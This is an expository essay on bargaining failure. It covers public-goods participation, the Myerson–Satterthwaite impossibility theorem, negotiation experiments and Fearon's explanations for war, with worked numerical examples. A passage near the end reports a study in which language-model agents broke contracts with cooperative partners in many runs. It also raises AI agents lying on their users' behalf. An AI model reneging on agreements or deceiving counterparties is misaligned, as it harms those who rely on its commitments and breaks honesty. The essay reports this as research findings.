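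All four would like to be the one who stays out, and nothing about the game picks out who it should be. If they can't settle this beforehand, each might participate with some probability *p*. In equilibrium, *p* must make participating and staying out equally attractive. Participating gains a player $2 if exactly two others participate, because it turns $10 into $12. It costs $6 if all three others participate, and otherwise makes no difference. The gain and the cost balance when

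2 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 6 × *p*³,

which gives *p* = 1/2. At least three of the four then participate only 5 times in 16, and each player expects $11.50. So the players capture just a quarter of what they could gain from cooperating, even though they reason perfectly, know all the payoffs and can sign binding contracts for free.

Larger groups do worse. With eight players and the same multiplier, a contract makes its members better off only if it has at least six of them. Each player participates with a probability of about 41%, and a contract forms only about 5% of the time. This fits the simulations by Dixit and Olson, in which people became less likely to participate as the group grew.

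A contract that is ideal for those who sign it can produce a worse result than a simpler arrangement. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, compared such contracts with an arrangement in which each participant decides alone how much to give. When the group was large and the public good was valuable enough, people expected to do better under the simpler arrangement, probably because an ideal contract provides more of the public good, which makes staying out more tempting.

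### Answers to Dixit and Olson

Defenders of the Coase theorem can object that nobody has clear property rights over a good that is open to everyone, whereas a private company could build the bridge and charge a toll. Ellingsen and Paltseva answer with an example in which the owners can exclude others. Two families have houses on an island without electricity and are considering a cable. Suppose a high-quality cable costs $32,000 and is worth $24,000 to each family, while a low-quality cable costs $25,000 and is worth $20,000 to each. The families do best by buying the high-quality cable together and splitting the cost equally, which leaves each $8,000 better off.

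If one family refuses to join in and plans to buy access later, when the two will split the value of that access equally, the other family has to pay for the cable itself. It would gain 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. The family that refused gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. If both families refuse, neither gets electricity. One of the researchers used to rent a house on an island like this near Stockholm, where the neighbour wanted electricity and the landlord didn't want to contribute.

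The two-family result seems to depend on the details of the bargaining. The researchers assume that a family that stays out also can't make an early offer, which they admit is debatable. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's later *Confining the Coase Theorem*, a different model of contracting always leads two players to an efficient outcome, at least in the kind of equilibrium they consider. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some situations every such equilibrium is still inefficient.

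A more serious answer is that the players can renegotiate. After three players in the $10 game have signed, the group is still $6 short of the best total. Okada points out that the three could offer the fourth a share of that $6 for contributing. If all four split it equally, the free-rider ends up with $23.50 and the others with $13.50 each. Okada proves that when talks are unlikely to break down between rounds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at the start. Under some further conditions, everyone joins eventually as long as the talks continue.

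Okada's model supports the expectation that rational agents will coordinate, because it shows that perfect reasoners can overcome the participation problem if they have plenty of time to talk, know each other's payoffs, and have contracts that bind at no cost. Intelligence alone provides neither the contracts nor the knowledge of payoffs.

The original problem arises because three rational players can't credibly threaten to walk away from a deal worth $12 each. On Clifton's list, this is an inability to commit. If the three could bind themselves in advance to contribute only if the fourth did too, the fourth would do best to join. Dixit and Olson also describe a form of coercion that restores efficiency, and governments do something similar when they use taxes to pay for sea walls.

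Ordinary people may solve this problem more crudely, by refusing to go ahead unless everyone joins. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game, and the results were closer to full efficiency than the theory predicts. In another experiment that Okada cites, groups of four could set up an institution to provide a public good. They were reluctant to go ahead if anyone stayed out, and about 75% of the institutions they did set up included all four. If a free-rider expects the others to refuse, there is no point in staying out, even though refusing a profitable deal looks like a mistake. Smarter players who always took the $12 would lose this advantage unless they found another way to make their threat to refuse believable.

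## Private information in trade: the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In Okada's model, rational players can reach an efficient deal partly because they know each other's payoffs. The phone's owner, who would take $150, and the buyer, who would pay $200, each know only their own limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that in many situations like this one, no way of bargaining lets two perfectly rational traders make every sale that would benefit them both.

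### The four conditions

The theorem concerns a seller with one item and one potential buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only how likely each possible value is for the other. Each trader's value can lie anywhere within a range, which may differ between the two. The values are independent, so traders learn nothing about each other's value from their own. Both traders are risk neutral, meaning they like a fifty-fifty chance of $100 as much as a certain $50.

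Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether any bargaining procedure could meet four conditions:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.
- Each trader does best by reporting their value truthfully, provided the other does too. Economists call such a procedure incentive compatible.
- Taking part is voluntary. Traders who know their own value, but not yet the other's, never expect to lose by joining in.
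- No outsider has to put in money.

If the two ranges overlap by more than a single point, no procedure meets all four.

The overlap matters because it leaves both traders unsure whether a sale is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the seller's value was between $100 and $160 and the buyer's between $170 and $220, the traders could fix the price at $165 and always trade, and neither would have a reason to lie.

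Economists already knew how to meet some of the conditions together. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had designed procedures that are efficient, need no subsidy and give traders reason to be honest, but some traders would expect to lose by taking part. Trading at a fixed price is voluntary, needs no subsidy and gives traders no reason to lie, but when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, it misses some sales that could benefit both. If the price is $165, an owner who values the phone at $170 won't sell it even to someone who would pay $200.

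### Why bluffing doesn't get round the theorem

A result called the revelation principle shows that dropping the honesty condition doesn't help, even though hagglers exaggerate all the time and still make deals.

A broker who knows how each trader would bluff at each possible value can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, however much bluffing it involves. The traders tell the broker their real values in confidence, and the broker bluffs for them, so the same sales happen at the same prices. Neither trader can gain by lying to the broker, because a lie would only make the broker play a different strategy on their behalf, and their original strategy was already their best.

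So every equilibrium of every procedure has an honest counterpart with the same results. This means that if no honest procedure can be efficient, no procedure can. The theorem therefore covers sealed bids, months of haggling and the AI mediators that Forethought imagines.

### Where the money runs out

If somebody else pays for it, it's easy to find an efficient procedure that gives both sides a reason to be honest. Suppose a mediator asks both sides for their limits. If the buyer's limit is higher, the phone is sold, the buyer pays the seller's stated limit, and the seller receives the buyer's stated limit. In the phone sale, the buyer pays $150 and the seller receives $200.

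Neither trader gains by lying. The buyer's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price, so understating the phone's value risks losing a good deal, and overstating it risks paying more than the phone is worth. The same reasoning applies to the seller. But the mediator has collected $150 and paid out $200. The sale creates a total gain of $50, and each trader gains $50, so somebody has to supply the other $50.

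A cleverer procedure can't do this more cheaply. A buyer who values the phone at $200 can always claim to value it at $199. They would then get the phone as often as a real $199 buyer, on the same terms, and gain $1 more than that buyer each time. To prevent the lie, the procedure must leave the $200 buyer better off than the $199 buyer by at least $1 times the $199 buyer's chance of getting the phone. The same goes for $199 and $198, and so on down to the lowest possible value. Adding up these steps gives the least that each buyer must gain for the procedure to prevent lying.

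Efficiency determines each trader's chance of trading, because the buyer must get the phone whenever the seller values it less. Each trader's expected gain is therefore the same under every honest and efficient procedure, apart from a fixed bonus or fee for each side. A fee could cover the mediator's losses, but a buyer with the lowest possible value or a seller with the highest would refuse to pay it, because each expects to gain little or nothing from trade.

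Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the exact shortfall. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the seller's value is below *t*, and *G*(*t*) the chance that the buyer's value is below *t*. The smallest subsidy that makes honest, efficient and voluntary trade possible is

∫ *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *t* runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. The expression inside the integral is the chance that a price of *t* would suit both traders. When the ranges overlap, it is positive throughout the overlap, so the subsidy can't be zero.

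### How much the traders lose

The theorem alone doesn't determine how large the loss is. Myerson and Satterthwaite work through a case in which each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To give dollar figures as well, let 1 stand for $240.

The buyer values the item more in half of all pairs, and in those pairs the average difference is 1/3. If every such pair traded, the expected gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or $40.

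Under an efficient procedure, a buyer with value *v* gets the item with probability *v*, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. Adding up the steps from 0 to *v* shows that an honest procedure must leave this buyer an expected gain of at least *v*²/2. This minimum averages 1/6 across buyers and, by the same reasoning, 1/6 across sellers. The traders must therefore receive at least 1/3 between them on average, but trade creates only 1/6. The subsidy must average at least 1/6, which equals the whole gain from trade.

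Without a subsidy, the traders have to give up some deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the difference in values must average at least 1/2 over the deals that go ahead, but it would average 1/3 if every beneficial deal went ahead. Dropping the deals with the smallest differences raises the average and sacrifices the least gain. Dropping every deal with a difference below 1/4 brings the average to exactly 1/2. The remaining deals happen with probability 9/32, so the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84% of the maximum.

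A profit-maximizing broker who controls the only way to trade would do worse for the traders, blocking every deal in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 1/2.

| | Smallest difference at which they trade | Share of worthwhile deals made | Expected gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a $40 subsidy | $0 | 100% | $40 |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | $60 | 56% | $33.75 |
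| Broker who maximises profit | $120 | 25% | $20, of which the broker keeps $10 |

A business that ran an AI mediator for profit could have the same incentive as this broker.

In the uniform case, 44% of the worthwhile deals fail under the best procedure without a subsidy, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gain. On eBay, at least 46% of the worthwhile sales of one popular phone never happened. Perfect reasoners could miss nearly as many in the uniform case, so a high failure rate alone doesn't show that people bargained badly. The comparison doesn't show that private information caused the eBay failures either, because values there may not be uniformly distributed.

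### Why smarter bargainers still bluff

A simple game reaches the 84% limit. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied traders who each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. In one equilibrium, a seller who values the item at *c* asks for

2*c*/3 + 1/4,

and a buyer who values it at *v* offers

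2*v*/3 + 1/12.

The seller asks for $60 plus two-thirds of the item's value to the seller, and the buyer offers $20 plus two-thirds of its value to the buyer. A seller who values the item at $90 asks for $120. A buyer who values it at $180 offers $140, so they trade at the midpoint, $130. But a buyer who values it at $144 offers only $116, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created a gain of $54.

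Economists call this kind of understatement shading, and it is rational because it raises the buyer's expected profit. The buyer with a value of $180 knows how sellers set their prices but not which seller this is. An honest offer of $180 would lead to a sale 75% of the time, with an average profit of $30 per sale, for an expected profit of $22.50. An offer of $140 would lead to a sale only 50% of the time, but the average profit per sale would rise to $60, for an expected profit of $30. A smarter buyer would make this calculation more reliably and reach the same answer.

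Intelligence could make things worse if it turns honest traders into strategic ones. But suppose the seller always asks for exactly what the item is worth to them. The $180 buyer then does best by offering $120, less than they would offer a seller who bluffs. Possajennikov and Saran (2023) explain in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* that bluffing a little more against an honest opponent gets a better price with less risk of losing the deal. They call such honest traders naive and show that adding some of them can in theory reduce efficiency, because everyone else may bluff more.

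Better reasoning can still help in two ways. The sealed-price game has many equilibria, including one in which the buyer always offers nothing, the seller always asks for the maximum and they almost never trade. Smarter traders might be better at avoiding the bad equilibria, although in the uniform case none can achieve more than 84% of the possible gains from trade. They might also make better guesses about each other's limits. If the buyer can tell from past sales that the seller's limit is between $140 and $160, and the seller can tell that the buyer's is between $190 and $210, the ranges no longer overlap and the theorem doesn't apply. But each side has a reason to hide its limit, and some gains will still be lost if the ranges overlap.

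### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem depends on all its assumptions, and dropping one can make efficient trade possible. Suppose the seller's value is either $100 or $400 and the buyer's is either $0 or $300, with even odds for each. Trade is worthwhile only between a $100 seller and a $300 buyer, and a fixed price of $200 always lets them trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite use an example like this to show that the theorem needs values that can fall anywhere in the range. If every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency is impossible again.

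The impossibility result can also be avoided when buyers' and sellers' values are correlated. Suppose buyers who value an item highly tend to meet sellers who do too. A buyer's real value is then evidence about what the seller will report. For each value a buyer might claim, a mediator can attach a bet on the seller's report, designed so that buyers who really have that value break even on average and all others lose money. If the bets are large enough, nobody gains by lying, and the mediator doesn't have to pay traders to be honest. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny worked out results of this kind in 1992. The bets may have to be enormous when the correlation is weak, and the mediator has to know the correlation accurately.

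Who owns the item at the start also affects whether bargaining can be efficient, which is a problem for the Coase theorem. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that two partners who each own half of something can always decide efficiently which of them should buy the other out, if their values are independent and come from the same distribution. A seller always gains from a higher price, but a partner doesn't know in advance whether they will buy or sell, so exaggerating their value could raise either the price they receive or the price they pay. In the uniform case, the buyout creates the same expected gain as the ordinary sale, $40, but honesty costs only $20 instead of $80.

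In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia drop a different assumption, about how traders value money. They show that two parties can trade efficiently despite their private information if they are averse enough to risk, or if their wealth affects how much they would pay strongly enough.

With many buyers and sellers, the problem nearly disappears. McAfee described a procedure that pairs the buyer who reports the highest value with the seller who reports the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on as long as the buyer's value is higher. All the pairs trade except the last. The buyers who trade pay what the last buyer reported, and the sellers who trade receive what the last seller reported. Nobody who trades can change their own price, so nobody gains by lying, and the buyers pay at least as much as the sellers receive. The procedure loses only the least valuable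 deal, which is worth at most 2% of the total gain when there are 50 worthwhile deals, but all of it when there is only one. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several other results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

For public goods, by contrast, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that private information can do more damage as a group gets larger. Each person's report then has less effect on whether the group builds the sea wall, so people have less reason to admit that they value it and pay a larger share.

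Two traders can get some of the benefits of a large market by bargaining over many items at once. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a procedure can achieve this by limiting how often each trader may claim each value. A buyer bargaining over 100 items then can't claim to care little about all of them, and does roughly best by being honest about which ones matter most. Businesses whose AI agents deal with each other constantly might be able to use such a procedure.

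In most of these cases, the traders do better because their situation has changed, not because they reason better. The same is true when traders can prove what an item is worth to them. These exceptions mostly support the view that institutions and verification matter more than intelligence, although smarter agents could help design such arrangements.

### People who talk before they bid

When people play the sealed-price game without talking, their prices usually fit the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found. In theory, letting them talk first shouldn't raise the limit, because talking and then bidding is another bargaining procedure, so the revelation principle covers it.

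But *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that pairs who communicated before bidding captured more of the possible gain than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. Many agreed on a single price that reflected both of their values, and then both bid it. A related experiment, *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman), compared pairs who talked in person, exchanged written messages or couldn't communicate. Communication again helped people do better than theory predicts, which the paper attributes to people revealing information and responding in kind.

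This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem applies to people who will lie whenever it benefits them, and many of these people evidently didn't. Saran (2012), in *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication*, adds that a few honest traders can lead strategic traders to exaggerate less if everyone talks before trading, because a trader who misstates their value too much might miss the chance to trade with an honest partner. Without that conversation, honest traders can have the opposite effect.

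Trust seems to affect how well people bargain. In *Trust and Truth* (2009), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues had anonymous pairs play a prisoner's dilemma and then bargain with each other. Talking made bargaining much more efficient when both had cooperated in the first game, but had no significant effect when one had defected. People who had cooperated with a defector lied more about their values and bid more aggressively.

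In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) describe bargaining between a seller whose cost is either 10 or 70 and a buyer whose value is either 30 or 90. Because each side has only two possible values, an efficient equilibrium exists, with prices of 30 and 70. Face-to-face conversation helped, but people still fell short of full efficiency because some misstated their costs or values and talks sometimes ended in deadlock.

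Talking also helps outside the laboratory. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied bargaining on eBay's German site after it let buyers and sellers attach messages to their offers. Negotiations typically succeeded 44% of the time, and messages raised the chance of a trade by eight percentage points for those who used them. The effect grew over the first four weeks as sellers changed what they wrote, which suggests that people had to learn how to use the messages well.

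These results fit poorly with both of the first two views. Private information caused less loss than a theory of rational, selfish traders predicts, but that was because people were more honest than the theory assumes, not because they were cleverer. A smarter trader who cared only about profit might stop being honest. AI agents' ability to match these results would depend partly on whether they're willing to lie for their users and whether their counterparts can tell.

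### Errors that better reasoning would fix

Some shading does look like a mistake. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, studied a version of the game in which traders receive a bonus for reaching a deal. This is the kind of outside subsidy that makes efficient trade possible in theory. If the bonus is large enough, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Yet traders still shaded their bids, at a cost to themselves. Better reasoners would stop, so this result supports the limited-minds view.

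Possajennikov and Saran found something similar in their 2023 study, which used the same costs and values but without conversation. Participants mostly repeated what had worked before and adjusted gradually, and they did not reach the fully efficient equilibrium. That equilibrium is fragile, though, because a buyer with a value of 30 has to offer the full 30 and so makes no profit from some trades.

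The researchers also programmed a computer to bid honestly and sometimes matched people with it. This didn't make people bluff more, although in theory it could have. They conclude that simple models of learning predict behaviour in this game better than equilibrium does. They note in their 2018 paper that the earlier results from the uniform case fit this explanation too. If a quarter of the players respond to an opponent who might bid anything, and the rest respond to players like that, their average bids match the equilibrium even though none of them reasons very far.

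### How much private information costs in practice

In the used-car auctions that Larsen studied, the possible gain from trade was between $2,442 and $5,045 per negotiation. At the low end, a seller might have been willing to take $5,558 for a car and a buyer willing to pay $8,000. The $9 to $59 lost to private information alone was at most about 2.4% of the possible gain, compared with 16% in the uniform case.

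The loss was small because the two sides' values overlapped little. The buyer valued the car more in 82% to 87% of negotiations, often by thousands of dollars. Even the best feasible rules would have missed some worthwhile sales, but mostly ones with little to gain, as in the uniform case. The auction probably helped by matching the seller with the highest bidder. Larsen estimates that the same bargaining process with a random bidder would have fallen $976 to $2,204 short of full efficiency.

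Actual bargaining wasted 17% to 23% of the possible gain on cars sold by dealers and 12% to 20% on cars sold by large institutions such as rental companies and banks. This is evidence that private information isn't the main cause of failure in this market, at least if the traders could have used the best rules. Smarter traders wouldn't necessarily recover the avoidable part of this loss by themselves, because the best rules would need a designer who knew how buyers' and sellers' values vary. Larsen's estimates took the equivalent of about a year on one computer. Advanced AI systems might make such rules practical, but the traders would then benefit from a new institution as well as from better bargaining.

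*Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, provides more direct evidence that skill matters. It examines tens of thousands of wholesale used-car negotiations in which a company's employees passed offers between the two sides by phone. The most successful mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the least successful, because they helped people agree faster, not because they persuaded those who disagreed to keep going. All the mediators worked within the same bargaining system, so the result supports the idea that greater skill can rescue deals without new rules or new ways to prove what each side claims.

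### AI agents with private information

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested AI agents on a harder task than agreeing on a price. One language model played a caterer and another a customer. The customer had a private budget and minimum requirements, while the caterer had private information about ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses. They negotiated a contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over several simulated weeks.

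When chance played little part, the agents negotiated contracts that benefited both sides and that both could keep. They struggled when prices and supplies were highly unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides. A simple negotiating program did better, even though it doesn't reveal its private information and only lowers its demands as the deadline approaches, so private information can't explain the whole shortfall. The agents also rarely added clauses about what should happen if something went wrong unless the researchers prompted them to. More capable models might avoid these planning failures, which fits the limited-minds view.

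Even after signing a good contract, the agents broke agreements with a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of runs, depending on the setting. They kept doing so when the contracts became easier to fulfil. Direct instructions or incentives to comply cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less. Better planning might help agents write a contract that benefits both sides, but it would also help them notice when they would gain by breaking it.

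## Private information and broken promises in war: Fearon's explanations

Governments also negotiate with hidden information and breakable promises, but no court can enforce their agreements, and failed negotiations can lead to war. Fearon argued that hidden information and breakable promises are the only convincing explanations for how fully rational governments could fight each other.

### Why a better deal exists

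Suppose two countries, A and B, disagree about how to divide a territory worth 1 to each of them. In a war, A would win the whole territory with probability *p*. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*. On average, A would end up with *p* − *a* and B with 1 − *p* − *b*.

Now suppose they negotiate and A gets a share *x*. A prefers this to war if *x* is above *p* − *a*. B gets 1 − *x* and prefers this to war if *x* is below *p* + *b*. So both prefer any division with

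*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so a range exists whenever fighting costs something. Fearon gives the example of two sides dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

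This assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival. Fearon thinks few leaders have enjoyed it, with Hitler as a possible exception. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that even leaders who like gambling would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that wars occur because nothing prevents them, since no world government can punish an attacker. Fearon agrees that this matters, but asks what stops governments from settling their disputes without war.

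### Gambling on the other side's resolve

One answer is that a government may not know how much its rival would accept. Suppose A would win half the time and a war would cost A 0.1. War would cost B either 0.1, if its people care a lot about the territory, or 0.4, if they don't. B's government knows which, but A's government thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

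A determined B, with a cost of 0.1, expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it accepts any demand up to 0.6. A reluctant B expects only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it accepts any demand up to 0.9. This gives A two sensible choices:

| A's demand | If B is determined | If B is reluctant | A's average result | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Accepts, A gets 0.6 | Accepts, A gets 0.6 | 0.60 | 0% |
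| 0.9 | Fights, A gets 0.4 on average | Accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.65 | 50% |

A does better on average by demanding 0.9, even though this leads to war half the time. The war costs the two sides 0.2 in total, and both would have preferred any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6. But A's government knew the odds and chose correctly. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A can't learn B's costs and A's own costs are low enough.

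Even a reluctant B would claim to be determined, because it gets 0.4 if A demands 0.6 and only 0.1 if A demands 0.9. A's government knows this and ignores the claim. Fearon shows that in this kind of bargaining, talk that doesn't itself change either side's payoffs leaves the risk of war unchanged, at least as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random.

To be believed, a government has to do something that one reluctant to fight wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising troops or making a public threat that would humiliate its leader if the country backed down. These signals can work because they are dangerous, so a government may have to risk war to show that it is willing to fight. Countries also fight to build a reputation. Some people explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam this way, and a small country may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to conquer.

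The weeks before the First World War show how hard it is to convince a rival. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate threats against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

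Better prediction would reduce this risk if it were accurate enough. In the example, A should demand 0.6 only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to be determined. Suppose A's analysts can tell with 80% accuracy whether B is determined or reluctant. A would then demand 0.6 when they predicted a determined B and 0.9 when they predicted a reluctant one, and the chance of war would fall from 50% to 10%. With 55% accuracy, A would demand 0.9 whatever the analysts predicted, and the chance of war would stay at 50%. As with buyers and sellers, the benefit could disappear if B also became harder to predict.

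### Agreements that the rising side will break

War can also break out when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose a rising country and a declining one share a territory that produces a payoff of 1 each year. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory for good. The declining country would win with probability *p* this year but only *q* in any later year, and fighting would reduce its payoff by *c*. Both countries value a payoff next year at *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is the discount factor. Each year the rising country proposes a division, and the declining country accepts it or fights.

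If *d* is 0.9, everything the territory will ever produce is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 today, or 1/(1 − *d*). If the declining country fights now, it can expect

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

If it waits, the rising country will offer it just enough next year to prevent a war, which is worth *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c* at that point. The most the rising country can do to buy peace now is to give up this year's entire output, which is worth 1. So the declining country attacks if

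*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*) + *c*(1 − *d*)².

Let *d* be 0.9, *p* be 0.8 and *c* be 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.105, and the result depends on how far the declining country's chances will fall:

| Later chance of winning (*q*) | *p* − *dq* | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
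|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.440 | 7.50 | 4.15 | War |
| 0.78 | 0.098 | 7.50 | 7.57 | Peace |

When *q* is 0.4, both countries would still prefer a deal to war. Receiving 0.77 every year would be worth 7.7 to the declining country, more than the 7.5 it expects from war. The rising country would get 2.3, compared with at most 2 from fighting now. But from next year, the declining country would accept as little as 0.35 a year rather than fight. Both governments can foresee that the rising country would therefore cut the declining country's share, and that nothing could prevent this.

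As Fearon puts it, the declining country in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by the other country. Better reasoning doesn't help, because neither government has made a mistake. Foresight can even cause the war, since a government that didn't notice its country's decline would have stayed at peace.

Raising the cost of war does little to prevent it in this example. A higher cost makes the declining country less willing to fight now, but it also lets the rising country offer it less later. If *q* is 0.4, the declining country still attacks unless the war would cost it more than 7 of the total 10. Letting the rising country give away some of its new strength would help more. Fearon notes that a European power that gained territory was once expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

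With these numbers, even a fall in the declining country's chances of winning from 80% to 77% would cause a war. In Powell's version, war permanently destroys a share of what the countries are fighting over, which makes peace easier to keep. If war destroys 20% of it and both countries care almost as much about the future as the present, the chances have to fall by more than 25 percentage points to cause a war.

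### First strikes, strategic territory and holy sites

A country may also break an agreement because attacking first gives it an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The threat of later punishment can't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to carry it out.

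Suppose A and B are equally strong and war costs each of them 0.1 of the value of the disputed territory, but whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Each can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from attacking first, and no division of the territory can give both of them that much. In general, no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a country's chance of winning by more than the total cost of the war. Here it raises the chance by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, and the total cost is 0.2.

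Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer. A first-strike advantage seems more likely to narrow the bargaining range, so that other problems are more likely to end in war.

Sometimes the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that suggests this problem arises in fewer cases. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side keeps giving ground and no war happens. War requires a concession that shifts power sharply, as giving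 up a mountain pass might.

Powell shows that all these commitment problems work in much the same way. War becomes unavoidable if what one side can expect from fighting is about to improve by more than the two sides together would save by staying at peace. In the example where *q* is 0.4, suppose a war would also cost the rising country 0.5. It could expect 1.5 from fighting now and 5.5 from fighting next year, which is worth 4.95 today. That is an improvement of 3.45, while the two sides would save only 1 by staying at peace. If *q* is 0.78, the improvement is only 0.03, which is less than they would save. First strikes fit the same pattern, because a country that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to attack first.

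Fearon doubts that countries fight because some things can't be divided, since governments can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who would be king of Spain. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but domestic politics made this unworkable. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is always really a commitment problem, as in the example of the holy site and the lottery.

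Keeping the peace can also be expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might then have a duty to start the war at the most favorable moment. Powell treats this as another commitment problem. Two countries could save a great deal by disarming together, but neither can be sure the other would stay disarmed.

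### Overconfidence and suspicion

These explanations show how perfect reasoners could end up at war, but real leaders may fight because of mistakes in their reasoning. If both sides overestimate their chances of winning, they may see no division that both prefer to war, just as the plaintiff and defendant couldn't settle because their predictions were too far apart.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon think that this kind of error is common and usually favours war. Their essay *Hawkish Biases* (2009) lists seven biases, nearly all of which make an aggressive adviser sound more convincing than the facts justify. One is overconfidence. In a survey they cite, 94% of university professors considered themselves better teachers than their average colleague. In an experimental wargame, players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have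 overestimated how well they would do, although the effect was statistically significant only among men.

Another bias leads people to blame an opponent's character for behaviour that the situation explains. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real views. They mostly assumed that the writers agreed with their essays, even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take. A government with this bias might see a rival's defensive preparations as proof of hostility. People also tend to think less of a proposal just because it comes from an enemy.

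The evidence for these biases comes mostly from experiments unrelated to war, and Kahneman and Renshon admit that they can't prove that a bias caused any particular decision. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), the journalist Matthew Continetti objected that doves are just as biased, because they take a rival's peaceful behaviour at face value as hawks do hostile behaviour. Kahneman and Renshon wish that more politicians in the 1930s had blamed Hitler's character for his actions, so clearer thinking might have made some countries fight sooner.

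Ordinary expertise doesn't seem to remove these biases. Professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students, and students who had learned about the error in the Castro experiment kept making it. In another study, people who spent several minutes thinking about the other players' motives in a computer game became more suspicious of them. Thinking longer isn't the same as thinking better, but the study suggests that an agent could use extra intelligence to come up with more elaborate reasons for distrust.

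### Can rational experts disagree?

Fearon assumes, in the spirit of Aumann's theorem, that two rational people with the same information will agree on how likely something is. So if two rational governments disagree about who would win a war, at least one must know something the other doesn't.

Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, finds this implausible because thoughtful, dispassionate experts often look at the same facts and make very different predictions, based on different theories of how the world works. Nobody can work out the odds in a war as they could the odds of rolling a five with two dice, so a government that starts one is guessing, however rational it is.

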